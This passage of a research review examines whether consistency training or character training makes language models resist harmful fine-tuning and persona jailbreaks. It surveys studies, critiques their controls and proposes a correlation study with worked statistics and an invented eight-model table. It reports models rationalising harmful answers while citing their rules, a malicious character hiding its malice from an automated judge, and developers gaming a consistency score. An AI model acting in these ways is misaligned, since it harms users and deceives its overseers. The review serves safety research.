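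Another experiment changed the harmful data instead of the model. After each piece of bad advice, the researchers added a request to reflect on the answer, followed by the original model's reflection. On financial advice, average alignment settled at 75 to 80, compared with about 50 without the reflections and 85 to 90 for the goodness character. In the main experiment, the characters beat the baseline on this dataset by only 4 to 9 points, so the settings were probably different. Adding reflections could protect a fine-tuning service but not published weights, because an attacker has no reason to add them.

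### Objections to the character experiment

The most serious objection is that the experiments lack a neutral copy for comparison. On Qwen, characters with little in common gave almost the same protection, which is close to what we would expect if any extra training slowed later fine-tuning. The sarcastic Llama shows that the content of character training can matter, but it doesn't show that a good character protects more than neutral training would. Birardi agreed that controls were needed. The plan was to train one model on a "neutral constitution", with traits such as responding to questions when asked, and another on varied ordinary data. A third might get standard training in being helpful and harmless. No results from these controls appear to have been published.

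Commenters also questioned the measurement. The main results depend on one automated judge. In preliminary checks, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the characters consistently, but all of these judges may miss the same things.

The misaligned character's constitution describes a quiet pleasure in causing harm and a preference for subtle influence over open hostility. Yet before any harmful fine-tuning, the character scored 98.1 out of 100 for alignment on 80 answers. Birardi's explanation was that the questions failed to bring out its misalignment. A commenter found this surprising because, in their experience, a single exchange on similar questions is more than enough to reveal misalignment. The character training had changed the model, whose accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had dropped from 54.7% to 35.6%. The character's rate of 6.0% after harmful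 fine-tuning is poor evidence that a malicious character protects a model, because a judge that missed its malice before the attack could also have missed it afterwards.

The researchers also looked for signs of protection in the model's activations. During harmful fine-tuning, the goodness version's activations moved less than the baseline's along a "misalignment direction" in every layer. But the researchers had defined this direction by how the baseline's activations moved during the same kind of training, so most other models would move less along it, even if they became just as misaligned in a slightly different way.

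The main gap in the evidence about consistency is that nobody scored how consistently these models behaved before the attack. That character training made them more consistent is inferred from how the method works. One commenter reported initial results in which the loving Llama resisted persona-based jailbreaks better than both the original Llama and the goodness version. But neither the loving nor the goodness version showed severe misalignment after the attack, so it is unclear from these results whether their difference in resistance to personas mattered.

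Most of the characters are available to download, so a tester could fill this gap using only prompts. Llama would be the better choice because its rates differ by far more than chance would explain. Even then, the test would measure emergent misalignment after a fixed attack, not how much fine-tuning an attack requires.

### Reinforcement learning against a trained character

A later study comes closer to measuring how much effort an attack takes. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules, including one to avoid harm. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded answers more likely, to teach it to answer harmful requests rewritten as math problems. The training penalized harmful answers to the same requests in plain wording.

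Before this attack, the original model gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests and 8% of the rewritten ones. The character-trained models gave fewer harmful answers to the rewritten requests, so they were more consistent across this change of wording. After 60 steps of the attack, the rate of harmful answers was 82% for the original and 60% for the character-trained models. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. If a model counts as broken once its rate reaches 50%, both kinds broke within 60 steps. With a threshold of 70%, the original still broke within 60 steps, while the character-trained models probably took between 60 and 120.

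This gives the claim some support, since the more consistent models lasted longer. But the delay might come from their lower starting rates of harmful answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward harmful answers that a model gives, so a model that gives fewer at first has less to learn from. The rule against harm doesn't seem to be responsible, because training on a constitution without it produced about the same delay. A generally stable character could explain that result, but so could any extra training slowing the next round. The study covers one model and ran character training only once for each constitution.

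The character-trained models usually still referred to their rules when they gave harmful answers, but reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Written reasoning of this kind preceded 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% of the original model's. A model can therefore keep referring to the same principles while its decisions change, which is another reason to score decisions instead of stated values.

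### Training that improved resistance to both personas and fine-tuning

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), comes closest to providing evidence on consistency and harmful fine-tuning together. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on only the usual data.

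When a prompt assigned a persona that gives bad medical advice, the comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.336, less than half as much. A helpful medical persona raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model still responded to personas.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell.

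| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice nearly as well, but the damage spread much less to other areas. This counts against the single-lever account, which predicts that a model with a unified character will also fail in areas the harmful data doesn't cover.

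The comparison has a serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. The model in the middle column had no reinforcement learning, so the protection could come from reinforcement learning in general. Khursheed and colleagues describe this comparison as matched for compute, which is true of the persona test but not of the fine-tuning test. The trait-trained model also refused more often than the matched model on alignment tests (23.9% compared with 13.2%). Fine-tuning the matched model on the same bad medical advice would provide strong evidence on whether the traits are responsible.

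### How little conflicting data it takes

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral control, and its results are less encouraging. Midtraining continues pretraining on documents before a model learns to act as an assistant. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional dispatcher of trading ships, who follows a charter of fair rules in one version and maximizes profit in another. A control model got the same amount of unrelated text. All the models then learned the dispatcher's task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice.

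On new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 training examples favored profit instead, this fell to 13%. The reverse change cut how often the profit model chose profit from 92% to 46%. In chat, however, the two charter models knew the charter equally well and endorsed it about equally often. A consistency test made of questions about the model's principles would have missed nearly all of the change.

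This result doesn't show that 2% harmful data would override any model's trained character. The task is artificial and involves no refusals. The models also saw the conflicting examples while first learning the task, before they had any established behavior to overcome. The result is better evidence of what documents about good character can do by themselves than of how durable a character is once a model has practiced it.

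### Consistency training

Character training changes much besides consistency. Consistency training is a more precise intervention, because it teaches a model to answer a disguised request the same way it already answers the plain one. If the model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, it should also refuse when the request comes inside a film script.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of the idea. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers the plain request x. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes that answer y more likely when the model gets the disguised request x′, by minimizing

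−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The other version, activation consistency training, minimizes the squared distance between the model's activations for the disguised request and the original model's activations for the plain one. It matches activations only on the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching them at every position made the models behave erratically.

The researchers first tested whether matching activations could help by copying them from the plain prompt to the disguised one, without any training. On questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, Gemma 2 2B avoided adopting that answer 86% of the time with the copied activations and 49% without them. Training models to match activations and training them on the answers reduced this flattery about equally in models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but training on the answers worked better against jailbreaks.

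Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed where the training answers come from. The model being trained answers the disguised request itself, and a frozen copy of the original scores each token as if it had received the plain request. Training reduces the average of

log p_model(yₜ | x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p_original(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

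so tokens that the original would find unlikely become less likely. This lowered the rate at which models adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the older answer-based method reached 11.2%. Against an attacker trained separately on each model, about 99% of jailbreaks failed. The figure for the older method is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives 87% as the share of attacks that failed, while its introduction gives 87% as the share that succeeded. The older method also cost one model 28 points on a math test, a loss that the new method largely avoided.

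Neither study appears to have subjected the resulting models to harmful fine-tuning, and no other published study seems to have tried it. This is surprising, because consistency-trained models are the natural place to test the claim. They may also help separate consistency from the depth of refusal. Both answer-based methods probably act mostly on the opening of a response, because the later tokens of a refusal give little training signal. In the method of Han and colleagues, the frozen original model would tend to continue a harmful answer after a harmful opening, so it would do little to correct the later tokens. If this reasoning is right, consistency training should make a model refuse harmful requests under more disguises without making its refusals much deeper.

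The tester trains one copy of the model on its own refusals paired with disguised requests, and a control copy on the same refusals paired with the plain requests. Both copies train for the same number of steps. If the first copy is more consistent than the control, refuses to the same depth and needs more harmful examples before it stops refusing, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If both stop refusing after about the same number of harmful examples, consistency is at most a sign of something else that protects the model. The tester should also check how much training changed each copy's weights, since a model that already refuses the plain requests has little to learn from them.

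### Changing the character inside the model

Some researchers change a model's character by editing its activations while it runs. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, mapped directions that correspond to personality traits, including one for "evil" and a broader one for whether a trait is socially good or bad. Misalignment rose above 40% when they removed these directions and fell below 3% when they amplified them.

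It seems odd that removing an "evil" direction makes a model worse, especially since removing persona directions during fine-tuning eliminated broad misalignment in an experiment described earlier. The sign of the activation may explain it. Removing a direction v of length 1 from an activation h gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

A well-behaved model may have a negative value of h · v, meaning it sits on the opposite side from evil. Removal would then set that value to zero and bring the model closer to evil, while amplification would push it farther away. This is only a possible explanation, but it would let both results be true.

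Directions taken from the original model also controlled misalignment in versions that harmful fine-tuning had already corrupted. Aneja and colleagues conclude that such fine-tuning doesn't overwrite a model's representation of personality. This seems to conflict with the persona-model collapse that Costa and Vicente found in models' answers, unless the representation survives while the model loses some of its ability to use it. Before an attack, a tester could also record how far each model is toward the good end of this direction and how much personas move it. The finding doesn't show that the models farthest toward that end are the hardest to corrupt.

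### Changing the fine-tuning objective

Another way to stabilize a character is to constrain the fine-tuning that might disturb it. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey et al., 2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives on harmless tasks such as math and legal reasoning. It measured character drift by how often models endorsed statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

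With 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, endorsement clearly rose under ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, a method that explicitly requests bad behavior in some training prompts so that the model doesn't learn it elsewhere. Endorsement didn't rise significantly under the other two objectives with reported persona results, KL regularization and ORPO. KL regularization penalizes the model for moving away from its original predictions, and ORPO combines ordinary fine-tuning with a preference for safe answers over unsafe ones. The extra safety examples could explain part of ORPO's advantage, but endorsement still rose under DPO, which had such examples too.

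If a stable character protects a model, the training objectives that caused the least drift should also have left models hardest to jailbreak. The results only partly fit this prediction. After 800,000 tokens of math training, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, although only inoculation prompting caused clear drift. Inoculation prompting also led to higher math accuracy, at 73.5% compared with 60.0% for ORPO. Averaged over all amounts of math training, KL regularization had the highest attack success rate of the six objectives, at 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

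A questionnaire about dark traits measures character narrowly, and the attacks were jailbreak prompts after harmless training. Still, Vennemeyer and colleagues show that a model's resistance to attack can weaken while its self-described character stays the same, and that its self-described character can drift without a loss of resistance. Like the constrained loss described earlier, these objectives could protect a fine-tuning service but not published weights.

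## Run the correlation study and judge its result

A tester can check the claim directly with existing tools by scoring a set of models for consistency, applying the same harmful fine-tuning to each, and comparing their rankings for consistency and robustness. The prompting and training are fairly routine, so a wrong conclusion is more likely to come from the choice of models. Many open models are so closely related that 20 of them can provide far less information than 20 unrelated ones.

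### The procedure

The tester first chooses the models, ideally at least 20 from separate pretraining runs. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluator* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing two rankings, because results from smaller sets depend heavily on which models they include. With fifteen models, as in that study, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. Fifteen models are enough to tell strong agreement from none, but a study of that size would often miss a moderate correlation.

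Models with unrelated names can share an ancestor. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. With another test, they traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to layers of Llama 3.1-8B, so those two models shouldn't count as separate cases. The tests only detect shared weights and miss cases where one model learned from another's answers, so the tester should also read the models' documentation.

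Next, the tester writes down the scores, thresholds and exclusions before collecting any results. *RehearsalBench* (2026) is a useful template. It compared 12 models' rankings on a benchmark about changes at companies with their rankings on 33 real changes. Before running the benchmark, the researchers decided to count the rankings as agreeing if the rank correlation was at least 0.6, its 95% interval stayed above zero, and the correlation stayed at 0.4 or more when they left out any one model or data source. The correlation was 0.92, and the lower end of its interval was 0.50. The researchers also labeled one check as added after they saw the benchmark results.

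A consistency study could use the same criteria. It also needs one main consistency score, such as the drop in refusal under personas and changed contexts, and one main measure of attack effort, with a fixed threshold and capability limit. Testing ten unrelated consistency scores gives a 40% chance that at least one will reach p = 0.05 by luck.

Small samples make this much worse. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) looked for the best single predictor of each of 132 benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.99 between two tests from different categories, based on only five models. The paper attributes such values to the choice of models. With five models and 130 unrelated predictors, the best predictor would typically reach a correlation of about 0.97 by chance.

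The tester then measures consistency and refusal depth on the original weights, before any attack. Costa and Vicente found that even training on secure code makes a model's answers much less repeatable, so a score taken after an attack would partly measure the attack's effects.

Someone who hasn't seen these scores should run the attacks, because tuning an attack involves judgment, and a person who expects a model to be robust may stop looking for better settings too soon. Che and colleagues used a similar separation when they tested attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. Only the authors affiliated with the institute had access to the attacks. In a consistency study, the models can be given code names, but the attackers will still see how the models answer, so the blinding can't be perfect.

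Finally, the tester correlates the two rankings and checks whether consistency improves predictions for models that weren't used to fit the predictor. The tester can leave out each model family in turn, predict its robustness to harmful fine-tuning from refusal rate alone and then from refusal rate and consistency together, and compare the errors. Che and colleagues made a similar comparison when predicting how vulnerable models were to the worst prompt attack. When they used four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 if the four included tampering attacks. An even better test is to publish the formula and then apply it to models released later.

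### Other explanations for a correlation

A model's refusal rate is the most obvious confounder. A model that refuses more often may start farther from the attack threshold and may also get a higher consistency score. The tester can limit this confounding by including only models that refuse at least 95% of plain harmful requests, then adjusting for the remaining differences in refusal rate. The adjustment is imperfect because a refusal rate of 97% measured on 300 requests has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is large compared with the 95–100% range of the included models.

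To rule out blanket refusal, the tester could also exclude any model that refuses more than, say, 10% of harmless requests that look dangerous.

Model size may be related to both consistency and robustness. *RoParQ* (2025) found that models with more parameters usually answer paraphrased questions more consistently, though its questions tested knowledge, not refusal. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models developed more emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for reckless medical advice, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. If large models are both more consistent and easier to corrupt, size could hide a real benefit of consistency or even make the correlation negative. Choosing models of similar size, or adjusting for the logarithm of the parameter count, reduces this problem.

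Combining model families can also give a misleading correlation. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, post-trained Qwen3 models ended up less harmful after malicious attacks than their base versions (average scores of 0.76 versus 0.84 at 4 billion parameters), while instruction-tuned Llama 3 models typically ended up more harmful than theirs. If post-training makes models more consistent in both families, consistency could correlate positively with robustness in one family and negatively in the other, and the combined correlation could be positive, negative or near zero.

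Linguists have a similar problem when they compare related human languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that estimates one correlation between language families and another within them. In its example, two grammatical features were clearly correlated between families. Within families, the estimate was 0.50, but its interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98. A study of language models could easily find evidence that some developers' models are both more consistent and more robust, but no evidence on which of one developer's models to choose.

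The amount of safety training is harder to control for, because developers rarely publish it. More safety data could make a model both more consistent and more robust. In the four Llama-2 models trained by Perin and colleagues, the amount mattered even though refusal rates were almost equal. An outsider can still use consistency as a stand-in for the unknown amount, but a developer already knows the amount and needs a score that adds information beyond it.

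Capability can also distort attack cost, since a weak model may seem robust because its harmful answers are too vague to count. Fine-tuning can make answers incoherent too. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points on average for Qwen3-8B. They left incoherent answers out of the misalignment scores, which therefore cover a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers. When measuring attack cost, a tester should count incoherent answers as unsuccessful attacks and report how common they are. The tester should also check whether release date affects the results, since the two newest models in that study were the least susceptible.

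Twenty models are too few to adjust for all of these at once, because each additional control leaves less information for estimating the effect of consistency. The tester should handle most of them through the choice of models and adjust only for refusal rate and perhaps size. The tester should adjust for refusal depth in a second analysis, because consistency training might make refusals deeper. If it does, removing that effect from the main result would make a useful score appear not to predict robustness.

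### Released models or versions of one model

Most users want to know whether the more consistent of two unrelated models will also be harder to attack. A study of released models from many developers addresses this question, but for the reasons given earlier, it can't show that consistency causes robustness.

Checkpoints, the versions of one model saved during training, have the same size, architecture and pretraining data. Comparing them can show whether consistency and robustness to harmful fine-tuning rise together as safety training continues. But anything else that changes steadily during training will also correlate with both. Even fifty checkpoints from one run provide little evidence about other runs.

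In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They used 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two separate runs of the same safety training on each pretrained model. Then they recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The failure rates of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. Repeating pretraining therefore adds a much more independent data point to a correlation study than repeating safety training does.

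The results are less extreme for a model's overall failure rate, which is closer to what a consistency study needs. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the final round of safety training for 19%. These shares imply a correlation of about 0.8 between two models from the same pretraining run and about 0.5 between models from separate runs on the same data, although the intervals around the shares are wide.

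Chang and colleagues also show that one model is weak evidence about a training method. When they compared two datasets using one model trained on each, the ranking differed from that of the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Several pretraining runs per method are therefore better than one for testing whether a certain kind of training produces consistent and robust models.

These models, whose weights are public, would make a good middle option. They have the same size and safety training but come from 75 pretraining runs. If models trained on the same data have a correlation of 0.5, 75 models, one from each run, would give about as much information as 38 independent models. Attacking 1-billion-parameter models also takes little compute. But a result from such small models, all with one kind of safety training, might not hold for the models developers worry about most.

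### How many models the study really has

For n independent models, a correlation reaches p = 0.05 if it exceeds

t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t is the usual two-sided critical value. With 21 models, t is 2.09 and the correlation has to exceed about 0.43. With nine, t is 2.36, which gives the threshold of about 0.67 mentioned earlier. Rank correlations need slightly higher values in small samples, for instance 0.70 with nine models.

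Related models raise these thresholds. Take 20 models in five families of four, with a correlation of 0.6 between members of the same family. The formula used earlier for repeated answers to the same question gives

20 / [1 + (4 − 1) × 0.6] ≈ 7.1,

so the 20 models carry the information of about seven. With seven independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75, so a result of 0.5 that looks convincing for 20 models would be well within the range of chance.

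Strictly, this formula applies to the average of one score. For a correlation between two scores, it should use the product of their within-family correlations. If consistency and attack cost both have a within-family correlation of 0.6, the product is 0.36 and the 20 models count as nearly ten independent ones. Nobody knows the within-family correlation of attack cost, so it is reasonable to plan with the more cautious figure of seven.

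The right value also depends on what would change if someone repeated the study. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) found that the overall benchmark scores of models in one family had a correlation of 0.46 when they resampled individual questions, but 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects. With these values, the same 20 models would count as about eight or five independent models, respectively. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five language models classifying software packages gave about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

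The 21 models tested by Hossain and colleagues come from three families. Eleven are Llama 3 models or defended versions of one, eight are Qwen3 models and two are Mistral models. With a within-family correlation of 0.6, they provide less information than four independent models would, so the threshold of 0.43 doesn't apply to them. Adding models from new families would provide much more information than adding models from these three.

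Repeated attacks on one model don't increase the number of models in the sample either. Schreiber and Goldstein report p = 0.002 for the correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and later damage. That p-value fits a sample of 23, the number of model and seed combinations, but the study had only 12 models. Seeds of the same model share its initial alignment, so they aren't independent evidence of the correlation. With a sample of 12, the same correlation gives p ≈ 0.04. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that initial alignment didn't predict how much more damage insecure code caused than secure code (r = −0.15), which suggests that initial alignment tracks sensitivity to fine-tuning in general.

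The tester should calculate the confidence interval for a correlation across models by resampling whole model families. Domingues and colleagues published intervals that separate almost all neighboring models in their ranking, but they resampled test questions and trained each model only once per dataset.

### How noise shrinks the correlation

How much noisy scores weaken a correlation depends on their reliability, the share of the variation in a score that would show up again in a repeat of the measurement. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities of the two scores are 0.5 and 0.7, the expected correlation is

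0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.35.

With 20 independent models, a true correlation of 0.6 measured without noise would reach p = 0.05 about 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.35, this falls to about a third, so most 20-model studies would miss a real correlation. The tester would need about 60 models to get back to 80%.

The tester can estimate the reliability of a consistency score by splitting the requests in half, scoring every model on each half and correlating the two sets of scores. If this correlation is h, the reliability of the full test is 2h/(1 + h). For example, a correlation of 0.33 gives a reliability of 0.5. Chang and colleagues used this method on the 20 answers they collected per prompt, then divided each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities of the two measures to remove the effect of noise.

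In the example, that correction turns 0.35 back into 0.6. A study should report both figures, because the corrected one estimates how strongly consistency and robustness are related, while the uncorrected one measures how well a developer can predict robustness from the noisy score alone.

More reliable measurements can reduce the number of models the study needs. Four times as many requests would raise the reliability of the consistency score from 0.5 to 0.8, and five attack runs per model instead of three would raise the reliability of attack cost from 0.7 to about 0.8. The expected correlation would then rise to 0.48, and 32 models would be enough instead of 60. The extra requests take little compute compared with attacking another 28 models.

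### An invented study of eight models

Suppose a tester skips the entry requirement on refusal and studies eight unrelated models. The consistency score is the percentage of requests a model refuses when asked plainly that it also refuses under every persona. The tester attacks each model three times, with a limit of 500 harmful examples, and takes the median number of examples needed for the attack to succeed. The numbers in parentheses are ranks from lowest to highest.

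| Model | Refusal rate | Consistency | Examples needed in three attacks | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80% (1) | 61% (2) | 35, 40, 60 | 40 (2) |
| Birch | 84% (2) | 66% (3) | 25, 30, 45 | 30 (1) |
| Cedar | 87% (3) | 58% (1) | 60, 70, 110 | 70 (4) |
| Elm | 90% (4) | 70% (4) | 40, 55, 65 | 55 (3) |
| Fir | 92% (5) | 74% (5) | 80, 90, 150 | 90 (5) |
| Hazel | 95% (6) | 83% (7) | 310, >500, >500 | >500 (8) |
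| Oak | 97% (7) | 88% (8) | 95, 120, 130 | 120 (6) |
| Pine | 99% (8) | 79% (6) | 110, 160, 210 | 160 (7) |

Hazel didn't reach the threshold in two of its three attacks, but it can still take the highest rank. From top to bottom, the differences between the ranks for consistency and cost are 0, 2, −3, 1, 0, −1, 2 and −1. Their squares add up to 20, so the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 20 / [8 × (8² − 1)] ≈ 0.76.

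This correlation is just above the 0.738 required for p = 0.05 with eight models. It stays between 0.64 and 0.86 when any one model is left out, so the result also passes the kind of check that *RehearsalBench* used. A tester who stopped here would report that the result supports the claim.

But refusal rate has a rank correlation of 0.86 with consistency and 0.88 with cost. The partial correlation estimates what is left between consistency and cost after removing what each shares with refusal rate:

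(0.762 − 0.857 × 0.881) / √[(1 − 0.857²)(1 − 0.881²)] ≈ 0.03.

Almost none of the correlation remains. In this dataset, the tester could have predicted the order of the attack costs slightly better from plain refusal rates, which require no persona prompts.

This doesn't refute the claim either. With eight models, the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from roughly −0.74 to 0.77, so consistency could still predict much higher robustness or much lower. Among the three models that refuse at least 95% of requests, Oak is the most consistent and the easiest to break. That may be a problem for the claim, but three models are too few to settle it. The study's choice of models was poor, so a new study should start with models that refuse about equally often.

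### When developers train for the score

A correlation found today may not last if developers must reach a certain consistency score before release. They would have a reason to raise the score by the easiest method, which might not make the model any harder to attack.

Methods for training models to be more consistent already exist, including the consistency training tested by Irpan and colleagues. In *RoParQ*, fine-tuning on paraphrased questions made small models as consistent as much larger ones. If the large models in some group were more robust, small models trained this way would match their consistency scores but might not be as robust.

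To see how this weakens a prediction, suppose the consistency score is the sum of two independent parts. One comes from a stable character and has a correlation of 0.67 with the logarithm of attack cost. The other comes from training on the test's own kind of prompts and has no effect on attack cost. If the variance of the first part is 1 and that of the second is 0.25, the score's correlation with log cost is

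0.67 × √(1 / 1.25) ≈ 0.60.

Now developers start to train for the test, some much more than others, so the variance of the second part rises to 4. The correlation falls to 0.67 × √(1/5) ≈ 0.30, although the link between character and robustness hasn't changed. If all developers train until their models score 99%, the score no longer distinguishes between models.

A developer can also inflate the score without training for it directly, by making many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest. With a reliability of 0.5, about half of that version's lead over the average would be luck. Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen studied this problem on leaderboards. They found that 391 of 394 claims that one model was better than the one ranked just below it lacked statistical support, even before they accounted for selection.

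Keeping some personas and contexts secret would make the test harder to train for. Evaluators should also keep attacking a random sample of the models that pass, including models trained after the rule took effect. If they relied on the consistency score alone, they would not notice when it stopped predicting robustness.

### What each result would justify

Even a strong correlation leaves many mistakes about individual models. If consistency and attack cost follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the more consistent of two randomly chosen models is also the harder one to attack with probability

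1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

This gives 70% for a correlation of 0.6 and 86% for 0.9. A coin toss gives 50%.

Predictions of how many examples an attack needs are even less precise. Suppose that this number typically differs from the average by a factor of about three (0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), and that the score predicts 200 examples. With a correlation of 0.6, the 95% range is about 33 to 1,200 examples. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 75 to 540. A developer who can't take back published weights shouldn't rely on either prediction, especially since the attack test takes little compute compared with training the model.

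| Result | What it would justify | Could a developer skip the attack test? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation near zero, with reliable scores and many independent families | Giving up consistency as a general predictor | No |
| Correlation near zero, with noisy scores or few families | No conclusion; improve the scores and add families | No |
| Positive correlation that disappears after adjusting for refusal rate | Using the refusal rate, which takes less work to measure | No |
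| Positive correlation that disappears after adjusting for refusal depth | Testing depth directly; consistency may still serve as a rough substitute | No |
| Positive between families but unclear within them | Deciding which developers' models to examine first, but not choosing between versions of one model | No |
| Positive only among checkpoints of one model | Tracking that model's training between attack tests | For some intermediate checkpoints, but not for the released version |
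| Positive after adjustment, and confirmed on new families and new harmful datasets | Screening many candidate models and attacking the most promising ones | For candidates it rejects, but not before publishing weights |
| Negative correlation, especially when the attack data cover one category of harm | Treating high consistency as a reason to test whether damage spreads to other categories | No |
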